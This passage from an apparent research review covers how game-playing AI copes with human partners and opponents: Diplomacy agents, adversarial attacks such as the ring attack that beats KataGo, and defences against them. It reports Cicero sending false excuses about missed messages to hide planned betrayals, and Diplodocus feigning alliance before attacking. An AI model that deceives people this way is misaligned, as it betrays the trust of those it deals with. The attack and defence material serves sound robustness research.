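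A study with sixteen people then tested the piKL-trained AssistanceZero assistant. After a practice round, each person built the same house four more times in random order: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper who also couldn't see the blueprint. Participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break the other wrong ones itself.

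No participant worked with an assistant trained on an ideal builder, so the evidence that such assistants are worse comes only from simulations. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in a similar way, with a language model playing the user. The result would again depend on how closely the simulated user resembled a person.

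## What happens when cooperation and competition mix?

Diplomacy is a mixed-motive board game because each player has six opponents but can hardly win without help from some of them. Most of the research uses the no-press version, in which players cannot send each other messages.

### Seven powers and no messages

In Diplomacy, each of seven players controls a European power in the years before the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Players start with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each, and a player who gets 18 centres wins. If the game ends in a draw, each player's score under a common rule is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all seven players' squares. The scores add up to 1, so the average is 1/7, or 14.3%.

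Each turn, all the players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, help carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. Equally strong units block each other, so an attack on a defended province needs support.

A support order only works if it exactly matches the move it supports. Suppose France and England each have a unit next to a German army and both want to drive it out. They succeed if one attacks and the other supports the attack. If both attack, their attacks block each other, and if both support, nobody attacks. Without messages, each has to guess the other's order from earlier orders and from what players usually do in that position. This is a lever game like the one Hu and colleagues used, except that a failed attempt also leaves both players with an angry neighbour.

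Diplomacy is a zero-sum game because its scores add up to a constant, but von Neumann's guarantee covers only two-player games. Self-play still worked in six-player poker, where players have few ways to help each other.

### Training without human games

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. On each turn, one network proposes promising sets of orders for every player, and another estimates the value of the positions they lead to. DORA then computes an approximate equilibrium among these proposals, using regrets much as Pluribus does, and plays its own part of that equilibrium. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders, so the proposals may miss good ones, and DORA also tries small changes to the best proposals. It predicts all the other players with its own networks.

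The researchers first tested the method on a two-player version of Diplomacy in which only France and Austria compete. Five leading players, including the top-ranked player on a popular Diplomacy website, played 26 games against DORA after as much practice as they wanted. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall score was 78% after a correction for luck. DORA was still highly exploitable, since a program trained only to beat DORA won more than 85% of the time.

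In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one copy of an agent among six copies of another. Two of the agents, DipNet and SearchBot, had learned from human games. DipNet imitates people. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced SearchBot, which computes an approximate equilibrium for the current turn and assumes that on later turns everyone will play like a model of human players. SearchBot had averaged 26.6% in 116 anonymous games against people.

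| Single agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – |

Among DipNets, DORA scored above average, but much lower than SearchBot did. Among SearchBots, it scored slightly below average. But a single SearchBot among six DORAs scored almost nothing.

### Weak play or another equilibrium?

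DORA and SearchBot each did badly when one copy played with six copies of the other, so DORA wasn't simply a weak player. Being outnumbered doesn't explain the results either, because a SearchBot rebuilt with a different type of network scored 13.9% among six of the original SearchBots, which is about average. Both versions of SearchBot had learned from human games and so made similar predictions about other players.

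The researchers also trained a second DORA from a different random starting point. One copy of the first DORA scored 7.5% against six copies of the second, and one copy of the second scored 3.2% against six copies of the first. Both were trained by the same method, so they are unlikely to differ much in skill. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the two runs probably reached different equilibria. Six players who share an equilibrium can support each other's moves, but they can't coordinate in this way with a newcomer whose orders don't match theirs.

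This evidence is strong but doesn't show that DORA played its own equilibrium well. The seven-player version used a smaller network than the two-player one, and the researchers measured exploitability only with two players. Some of the loss may also come from unfamiliar positions, as it did in Overcooked.

### Finding the convention people use

An agent may need very little human data to tell which of several equilibria people use. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, had agents train by self-play while also matching a few recorded actions from the group they would later join. The agent maximises

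J(π) + λ Σ log π(a | s)

where J(π) is its reward in self-play, the sum covers the recorded situations s and actions a, and λ sets how much the recordings count.

In one test, ten agents drove around a grid and lost points when they collided. Across 20 runs of ordinary self-play, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. A new agent trained with self-play needed only 20 recorded actions, two from each driver, to learn which side a group used. Imitation alone failed with so few examples because they don't teach an agent how to reach its destination, which the new agent learned through self-play.

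Recordings can also lead an agent to a convention that self-play would miss. In a hunting game, a player earned 1 point for collecting a plant, and both players earned 5 if they caught a stag together. Hunting alone earned nothing, so agents trained by ordinary self-play gave up on hunting before they learned to cooperate. New agents trained with a moderate number of recordings from hunters often learned to hunt. They then scored more with a hunting partner than two self-play agents scored together.

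The partners in these tests were trained programs with fixed conventions and no reason to betray anyone. Human Diplomacy players are less reliable, but researchers have tens of thousands of their games to learn from. Bakhtin and colleagues started self-play from networks that already imitated people. Their best version scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, more than three times DORA's score.

That advantage faded with more training. The best version had trained for 50,000 updates, and by 300,000 the score had fallen to 28.4%. It fell even though training considered only orders proposed by the original imitation network. When the researchers let the proposals change too, the score after 300,000 updates was 18.6%. Lerer and Peysakhovich had proved that, in certain simple games, starting from observed actions never makes the right convention harder to reach. In Diplomacy, starting from human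 play helped, but self-play then moved away from it.

### A penalty for playing unlike people

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, kept the influence of human play in place while the program plans its moves. Their method is piKL, which Laidlaw and colleagues later used to model human builders. It starts from an anchor policy τ, cloned from human games. Each player i then maximises

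u_i(π_i, π₋ᵢ) − λ D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

π₋ᵢ is the other players' policies, and u_i is player i's expected reward. The KL divergence, D_KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)], measures how far a policy is from the anchor. It is zero when the two are identical and grows when the policy often chooses actions that people rarely choose. The player mostly maximises reward when λ is small and copies people when λ is very large.

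If the other players' policies are fixed and Q(a) is the expected reward for action a, the best policy is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose an ally can either keep helping the agent or attack it. People in this position attack 10% of the time. The ally expects a final score of 0.20 from helping and 0.22 from attacking. The formula multiplies the human odds of an attack, 1 to 9, by exp(0.02/λ).

| λ | Chance that the ally attacks |
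|---|---|
| Very large | 10% |
| 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.01 | 45% |
| 0.001 | Almost 100% |

A player who cares only about reward will attack for any gain, however small, and an agent that treats others as copies of such a player will expect every ally to do the same.

Jacob and colleagues tested how well their method predicted people's orders in 226 Diplomacy games. With λ = 0.1, it predicted them about as well as the cloned policy did, and it scored 1.4 times as much as the clone when playing against six copies of the clone. With λ = 0.001, it predicted people better than search without a penalty did, and scored slightly higher. DORA predicted only 29.1% of orders correctly. The researchers found similar benefits in chess and Go. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies the approach to Hanabi.

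### Different people, different lambdas

Using a single λ for everyone means assuming that all players follow habit and calculate to the same degree. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) instead drew each player's λ at random from several values. They used this method in self-play to train two agents, Diplodocus-High with values of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with values of 0.0001 and 0.1. Because the simulated players stayed close to human play, the agents also learned what positions are worth when people are playing.

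In actual games, both agents assumed that each of the other players' λ was one of four values from 0.0001 to 0.1. After the first turn, they chose their own orders with λ = 0.0001. The larger values describe how other people play, but to win, an agent should respond to those people as well as it can, even if its response is unusual.

In the example, an ally whose λ is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.1 attacks about 29% of the time. Suppose the agent expects a score of 0.20 if it guards its border. If it leaves the border open, it gets 0.24 if the ally is loyal and 0.14 if the ally attacks. The expected score for leaving the border open is 0.24 − 0.29 × 0.10, or about 0.21, so the agent should trust its ally. If people leave the border open only 20% of the time, an agent with λ = 0.1 would do so 22% of the time, while one with λ = 0.0001 would almost always do so. An agent that was certain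 its ally would attack would guard the border and lose the benefit of the alliance.

The real calculation is harder because each player's best choice depends on everyone else's, so the program adjusts all seven players' policies over many rounds before choosing its orders.

### A tournament with people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. The agents were two Diplodocus agents, DORA, and BRBot, which was trained as a best response to the cloned human policy, much like the human-aware agent in Overcooked. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which one. The organisers paid participants by the hour so that they had less reason to collude.

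The researchers ranked the 43 participants (including the agents) who had played at least five games. They used Elo ratings, which account for the strength of a player's opponents, and adjusted for which power each player controlled.

| Participant | Rank | Elo rating | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 162 | 25% | 13 |
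| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% | 50 |

Both Diplodocus agents clearly did better than DORA. Their lead over BRBot and the best people is much less certain, because the agents' average scores have standard errors of 3 or 4 percentage points. The researchers therefore conclude only that Diplodocus played at least as well as the experts in this group.

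Tests against other programs showed a larger gap. In a mixed group, the Diplodocus agents scored 28% and 29%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%. Agents that had started from human play but trained without the penalty scored 15% and 20%, depending on whether their proposals changed during training games. However, five of the eight other programs in the group used the same planning method as Diplodocus, which may have helped Diplodocus. A separate comparison during training gives more direct evidence for the penalty. Agents trained without it became worse at predicting human moves, even when they had started from human play. Diplodocus-High, which trained with the penalty, became much stronger and still predicted human moves well.

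Three expert players also reviewed games from the tournament without knowing which agent had played. One found that DORA made "easily avoidable blunders even when working alone", so its problems went beyond unfamiliar conventions. The experts also criticised how it dealt with people. As Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. It also attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. One expert thought it failed to allow for people sometimes choosing revenge over their best move.

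All three experts chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which. One called Diplodocus-Low's play "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". Diplodocus-High had trouble adapting to individuals. According to one expert, it often kept proposing the same alliance to a player who had already refused.

Knowing human conventions also helps an agent take advantage of people. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the expert player Markus Zijlstra recalls playing Austria against Diplodocus, which played Italy. After an early invasion, Diplodocus built fleets and repeatedly supported Zijlstra's units. The support had no military purpose, but players use such orders to offer an alliance. When Zijlstra began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus "immediately launched a crippling attack".

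### When the players can talk

In full Diplomacy, players negotiate in ordinary language before they write their orders. This makes the problem of conventions much worse for self-play. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that agents developing a language from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English.

Meta AI's Cicero, released in 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy by combining a language model with a version of piKL trained on human games. Its designers tied its messages to its plans, so it generally didn't lie about what it was going to do. Zijlstra, who helped develop it, explains that this was good strategy, because players who lie often lose their allies' trust. A filter also blocked messages that would harm Cicero's position. When Cicero planned to betray someone, the filter rejected every honest message it could have sent, so Cicero sent nothing.

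On the next turn, Cicero would often apologise for not having seen the player's message in time, though that was not the real reason for its silence. Dharna and colleagues report Zijlstra's guess that it had learned to do this from human games, where people often say such things after a silence. Players usually accepted the excuse unless Cicero used it on them repeatedly.

More recent programs start from general-purpose language models. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any such model play the full game. After each negotiation, the model must record its agreements, state whether it intends to keep them, and rate the other players on a scale from enemy to ally.

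*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to play Diplomacy without messages. The researchers generated games with DipNet and used piKL to work out which orders the model should learn. Because DipNet imitates people, the model learned human conventions indirectly. This training raised its score against six DipNets from 9.9% to 29.4%. In a mixed group of programs, none of which searched ahead during play, it scored 23.0%, compared with 20.8% for Cicero and 5.7% for DORA. Xu and colleagues estimate that it needed 1.5% as much training data as Cicero. They tested it only against other programs, so its lead over Cicero may not carry over to games with people.

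## How can weak players beat superhuman Go programs?

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so a program that had reached an equilibrium could not be exploited, even by very strange opponents. No Go program has reached one. KataGo plays far better than any person, but researchers have trained programs that beat it almost every time, even though they lose to human beginners.

### Robots that win by lying down

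Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) first tried this kind of attack in *Adversarial Policies*, on simulated robots from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* that had learned to compete by self-play. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it.

The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker to beat it. Because the runner no longer learned, it was part of the new blocker's environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning was enough. They could observe the runner's actions but didn't look inside its network.

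The new blocker drops to the ground, twists its body into odd positions and never stands up. It wins 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker, and needed less than 3% as many training steps as the runner.

The new blocker wins because of what the runner sees. When the researchers hid the new blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games. Hiding a normal blocker's position made the runner worse, as one would expect, and the normal blocker won 78% of games.

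An unfamiliar opponent was not enough to cause the failure. Blockers won less than 1% of games when they moved at random or lay still. In a penalty shoot-out, however, similar goalkeepers won 30–50%, so the robots' resistance to strange behaviour depended on the game.

In a sumo game, where falling over means losing, the attacker knelt in the middle of the arena. One opponent fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but two others did better. Gleave and colleagues also retrained the beaten robots against their attackers. This protected them from those attackers, but the same attack method then found new ones.

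The robots were not very good at their games, so more skilful programs might not have such weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program.

### Searching with the opponent's network

An ordinary self-play search models its opponent as a copy of itself. That copy may well avoid a trap that works only on KataGo, so the search would have trouble finding the trap. Wang and colleagues' attacker therefore uses KataGo's own network to generate KataGo's replies during its search.

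At its own turns in the search tree, the attacker follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α π_A(c) √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here x is the current position, V(c) is the average value the search has found after the move, and π_A(c) is the probability the attacker's network gives that move. S counts how much the search has explored from a given point, and α sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried. On KataGo's turns, the attacker instead samples a move from π_K, the move probabilities that KataGo's network outputs. The attacker must therefore be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but it doesn't need to see the network's weights.

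This forecast underestimates KataGo because it leaves out KataGo's search. To see how much of that search the attacker needs to simulate, Wang and colleagues looked at five positions in which the attacker had made a move that gave up a win against KataGo at a million visits. When the attacker simulated KataGo with ten visits, it found the right move in two of them. It needed 100,000 visits to find the right move in all five.

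The attacker starts with random weights and would lose every game against the full KataGo, so it first trains against early, weak versions. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a stronger version, and later to one that searches more. It learns only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would teach it to imitate KataGo.

### The passing attack

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19, and try to control more of the board than their opponent. They can also pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row.

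Wang and colleagues' first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute KataGo had used. The attacker takes one corner and scatters a few stones through the area KataGo controls. KataGo passes, the attacker passes too, and the game ends. Under the scoring rule in these games, KataGo gets no points for empty areas that the attacker's stray stones also border, so it loses.

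Some Go players objected that this is a technicality. When people finish a game, they agree on which stones are doomed and remove them before counting. KataGo would have won easily if the game had been scored that way. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under the scoring rule they used, received the rule as an input, and had its options for human-style play switched off.

KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 games. After its last move, it estimated that it had a better than 99.5% chance of winning and would win by about 134 points, but it was one move away from losing by about 86.

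So KataGo did make a mistake under the rules it was playing. But the attack reveals little about how well KataGo judges a fight, and it is easy to stop. It no longer worked once KataGo used 32 visits. The researchers also barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. This ban created a different weakness, because a player sometimes needs to pass to avoid ruining a good position. Another attacker learned to set up such positions.

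### A ring of stones

When Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker against KataGo with the ban in place, it learned to capture a large number of KataGo's stones. This attack doesn't depend on how players count the score.

Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group. A player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it, and its surrounding stones join up into a closed ring.
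2. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from the outside.
3. It fills the remaining empty points next to the ring and captures the whole ring at once, which usually decides the game.

KataGo has plenty of time to save its stones, for instance by capturing the small group inside the ring. In one typical game the researchers describe, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The attacker began the small group on move 20 and started to surround the ring around move 74. KataGo could still have saved its stones until move 189. According to the Go expert on the team, even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a way. In such games, KataGo's estimate usually stays above 99% most of the time, and it often collapses one move before the capture.

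The attacker used 600 visits per move against an undefended KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the attacker | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman with a little over 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker took a substantial amount of compute, 14% of that used for KataGo, but a version trained with about half as much as the full attacker already won 94% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

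The attacker is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and earned a rating of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. In all these games it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, so it made a mistake much like the self-play assumption. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped it much, because its attacks often fail even against other versions of KataGo.

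### People can learn the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then tried the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the attack against several more programs.

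The trained attacker did much worse against programs it hadn't trained against. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Its search kept predicting KataGo's replies, and these opponents often played something else. Pelrine couldn't calculate any program's replies exactly, but he understood the weakness they shared and could adjust his plan during the game.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

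### Three defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to protect a Go program. The simplest is to train it on positions from the attack. In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions in which a ring attack was under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Within months, the original attacker could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo used search.

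But Tseng and colleagues overcame the defence by retraining the original attacker against a defended KataGo. The retraining took 8% of the compute spent on the defence and raised the attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%. The new attack was a slight variation on the old one.

KataGo's developers then added positions from the new attacks to the training games. At 4,096 visits, an attacker that had beaten the December 2023 network in 65% of games won only 3% against the May 2024 network. The researchers responded by training another attacker, which made the ring larger and more oblong and won 75% of games against the May 2024 network. They started from an older attacker and needed only 293 further GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), compared with about 41,500 to train the May 2024 network.

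They also found a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo sometimes gives away two stones for no good reason in a position where it then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, so a group that KataGo had treated as dead survives. KataGo's input lists the moves this rule forbids, so it had the information it needed. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell quickly when KataGo searched more.

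A more thorough defence is to train KataGo and the attacker against each other repeatedly. Tseng and colleagues did this for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacker, and the rest were ordinary self-play to preserve its general strength.

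The final KataGo could beat every attacker it had trained against. But the last attacker, which it had not trained against, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained a new attacker from an early stage of the original one, without using the intermediate rounds. It won 81% of games at 512 visits after using less than 5% of the defender's training compute. The 5% figure slightly overstates the attacker's efficiency, because the defender's total includes the compute used to train all the earlier attackers. But the new attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds did provide some protection.

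All the attackers in the nine rounds used some form of ring. They varied its size, its position and the shape of the group inside. A person who knows how to defend against one version can defend against almost all of them, but KataGo had to learn them more or less one at a time.

The third defence changed the network itself. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, suggested that such a network might count a group's empty points by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information would keep circulating, so the network would count the same points repeatedly and rate the group as safe.

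Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, a type of network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. The program learned entirely from its own games and won two of three games against professionals, but it was still vulnerable to ring attacks. The original attacker, which had never played it before, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. A retrained version of the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

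This table shows how well attackers did against each network when they trained specifically to beat it:

| Defender | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defender's | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10% | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 13% | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% |
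| KataGo after nine rounds | 26% | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer | 467% | – | 78% |

The first row shows 10%, rather than the 14% Wang and colleagues reported, because Tseng and colleagues estimated that training KataGo took more compute. The transformer's attacker used more compute than the transformer did because the transformer had trained only briefly.

Pelrine again copied several of the attacks by hand. One took him more than 20 attempts against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third try with the larger ring. He found the transformer the easiest to beat.

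The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked was from May 2024. KataGo's developers began releasing networks with a larger design that month, so these results don't show how its 2025 and 2026 networks would do against such attacks.

In the nine rounds, training attackers to find new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training defenders against known ones. A faster way to find new attacks would therefore make this kind of defence more practical. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, a method called MADRID that looks, without training an attacker, for game situations in which a program plays badly.

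### A wrong forecast or a wrong judgement?

Most of the evidence suggests that KataGo loses to these attackers because it misjudges the rings, which hardly ever appear in its training games. It might also lose because it mispredicts the attackers' moves. Its search assumes that an opponent will play like KataGo, and the attackers play nothing like it.

The wrong forecast doesn't seem to be the main problem, since it should let other strange opponents beat KataGo too. Wang and colleagues tried simple programs that played at random, kept to the edge of the board, or mirrored KataGo's moves, but none did well once KataGo used at least four visits per move. A strange opponent usually plays bad moves, which KataGo can exploit without having predicted them.

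Changing a single stone can also correct the error. Tseng and colleagues built a position on an 11 × 11 board that contained a ring and that Black should win. With 512 visits, the transformer program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, without changing anything about the opponent, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

Wang and colleagues found the same effect in KataGo's network without search. They compared the network's internal activity on rings and on nearly identical positions with a broken ring. The activity differed strongly in a few places in the later layers. Training on ring positions had changed activity in the same places, which suggests that the training altered how the network evaluates the ring.

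KataGo can misjudge a position even when its opponent is an exact copy of itself, which makes its forecast of the opponent as good as it could be. Wang and colleagues constructed an artificial position that doesn't involve the usual ring attack and that Black can always win with a simple strategy. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time.

More search can make up for misjudging a position, because the program looks further ahead and may see the capture coming. Pelrine chose ten positions in which KataGo, searching with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. But attackers that train against deeper search learn to set their traps further ahead. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

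The two errors are related, though. The network learns to estimate who would win if two copies of KataGo played on. If neither copy would attack the ring, the ring is safe in self-play, and the estimate is wrong only for an opponent who does attack it. The opponent that KataGo imagines during search relies on the same network, so it is likely to overlook the attack too. A wrong forecast of the opponent's moves may make the problem worse, but it would result from how the network judges the ring.

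Self-play could also keep the error from being corrected. A player who wrongly thinks a ring is safe will learn otherwise if an opponent captures it, but in self-play the opponent is a copy that shares the belief and so rarely tries to capture the ring. Tseng and colleagues found that the convolutional network was not the cause, and they consider self-play a likely one. They suggest that playing only against an equal opponent that reasons in the same way may discourage exploration.

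The case against self-play is plausible but incomplete. The transformer became vulnerable early in training and stayed so as it grew stronger, as one would expect if self-play never exposes the error. But Tseng and colleagues didn't train a similar network by another method for comparison, and they accept that the problem may lie in deep learning more generally. They also don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. KataGo remained vulnerable to new kinds of rings even after training on many examples. If the network doesn't generalize from these examples, a lack of practice can't be the whole explanation.

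### Exploiters in Dota and StarCraft

Human players found weaknesses in game programs well before the attack on KataGo. OpenAI Five, which learned the team video game Dota 2 by self-play, won more than 99% of about 7,000 public games in 2019, though some players found ways to beat it. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, won its first ten games against professionals. Grzegorz Komincz won the eleventh, in January 2019, by repeatedly flying a few units into AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar kept pulling its army back to deal with them, which gave him time to build a stronger army.

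These opponents were expert players, so their wins are less surprising than those of a novice-level Go program. But they won in a similar way, by repeating something the program handled badly. A program that doesn't learn between games will keep making the same mistake, so a person needs to discover it only once.

AlphaStar's designers tried to find such weaknesses during training by replacing plain self-play with a league of many agents. The main agents learned to beat every agent in the league, including old versions of themselves. Exploiter agents trained to find flaws in the main agents or in the league as a whole, and the main agents then trained against them to become harder to exploit. An exploiter doesn't have to be a good all-round player, so it can try strategies that a copy of the main agent would never choose.

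Wang and colleagues suggest that leagues and similar methods may be more robust than self-play, though they take more compute. They also mention methods for approaching an equilibrium that have worked in poker and Stratego. Neither they nor Tseng and colleagues tested any of these in Go. The nine rounds of attack and defence were somewhat like a small league with one exploiter at a time, and new attackers still beat the defender. A league with many different exploiters might cover more of the possible attacks, but each exploiter would need to take little compute to train, and the last attacker in the nine rounds took about 1,000 GPU-days.

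## Can an agent learn to work with people without data about people?

Training against many kinds of opponent, as in AlphaStar's league, might also prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners without recordings of people. Several research groups have tried this approach in Overcooked and tested the resulting agents with human players. In driving, self-play without human data has produced very good scores, though so far only in simulation.

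### Partners who are still learning

Fictitious Co-Play, the method of Strouse and colleagues, has two stages. First, 32 agents learn to cook by ordinary self-play, each from a different random starting point, so some may learn to go clockwise round a kitchen and others anticlockwise. The program saves three versions of each agent: the untrained network, a partly trained version that scores about half as much as the finished agent, and the finished agent. In the second stage, a new agent trains with partners drawn at random from these 96 versions. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

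The earlier versions take no extra training, and they made a large difference. This table shows how many soups a team delivered per game, averaged over five kitchens, depending on which partners the agent had trained with:

| Test partner | Finished partners only | Finished partners with four network designs | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 4.7 | 7.0 | 10.6 |
| Varied self-play agents | 6.9 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
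| Untrained agents | 1.0 | 3.2 | 8.6 |

The number of agents mattered less. Training with three versions of each of only four agents still led to 8.4 soups with the human proxy, far more than training with 32 finished agents. This suggests that an agent trained only with experts fails in these kitchens largely because it never trained with a slow or clumsy partner, and less because of unfamiliar conventions.

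Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online, who each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents and earned 10 cents per soup. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a group of 32 that had trained together, or an agent trained with a behaviour-cloned human (p < .001 for each). People also preferred it to all three, though the preference over the agent trained with a behaviour-cloned human was only just significant (p = .047). It used both pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents mostly kept to one.

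The study doesn't show that simulated partners are generally better than human data. The cloned human was trained on half of five recorded games per kitchen, whereas Carroll and colleagues used half of about 16. It was also a single partner, compared with a pool of 96 simulated ones. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining varied partners with human-like ones.

### Partners who want something else

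All 96 partners had trained to deliver as many soups as possible, though some had barely started training. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, object that people often have other preferences. They built a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where the orders are for onion soup and tomato soup but the tomatoes are far away. Onion soup is quicker, so every partner in the Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to make only onion soup, and so did the agent trained with them. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent added onions, which made the soup worthless.

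Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, includes partners with preferences of their own. Each of these partners maximises a private reward

R_w(s, a₁, a₂) = w · φ(s, a₁, a₂)

where φ records which events the two players' actions have just caused, such as picking up a tomato, and w contains a weight for each event. The program draws the weights at random from short lists such as −10, 0 and 10. One partner may like handling onions and avoid delivering soup, for example. It trains alongside an agent that wants the ordinary game reward. Out of 36 such partners, the program keeps 18 that differ strongly in how often they cause each event. It adds 18 partners that play for the ordinary reward, and trains the final agent with all 36.

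Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed policy is part of an equilibrium under some hidden reward. This result is limited because people adapt as they play, and even a fixed human policy may need a more complicated reward than a weighted list of events. Someone also has to choose the events and their possible weights. In Distant Tomato, the possible weights for picking up a tomato were 0, 10 and 20, so the pool included partners rewarded for picking up tomatoes but none penalized for it. The designers used no recordings of people but still relied on their own idea of what people might want.

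The agent scored 278 with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes into pots. Agents from three other methods, whose training partners all optimized the ordinary reward, scored between 16 and 23 with the same partner.

Sixty volunteers then played with the agents, 12 in each of five kitchens. The researchers slowed the agents down by adding seven idle steps before each move, because people in earlier trials had felt they could contribute little alongside a fast one. After playing freely, people strongly preferred the Hidden-Utility agent in four kitchens, but in Coordination Ring they ranked another agent higher. When they then played for the highest score, the Hidden-Utility agent did clearly better in Counter Circuit and in a new kitchen with three pots, where it averaged 383 points and no other agent averaged more than 324. In Distant Tomato, it correctly added a tomato to a person's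 tomato soup an average of 1.4 times per game, while the other agents never did so.

### Many kitchens and one partner

Training a pool of partners is expensive, and the work starts again with each new kitchen. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, asked whether a variety of tasks could do the work of a variety of partners. In their method, an agent plays only with its own copy, but in constantly changing layouts. It maximises

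J(π) = E_m [ S(π, π, m) ]

where S(π, π, m) is the score that two copies of the policy π get in layout m. This is still self-play, and nothing in the formula rewards the agent for getting on with strangers.

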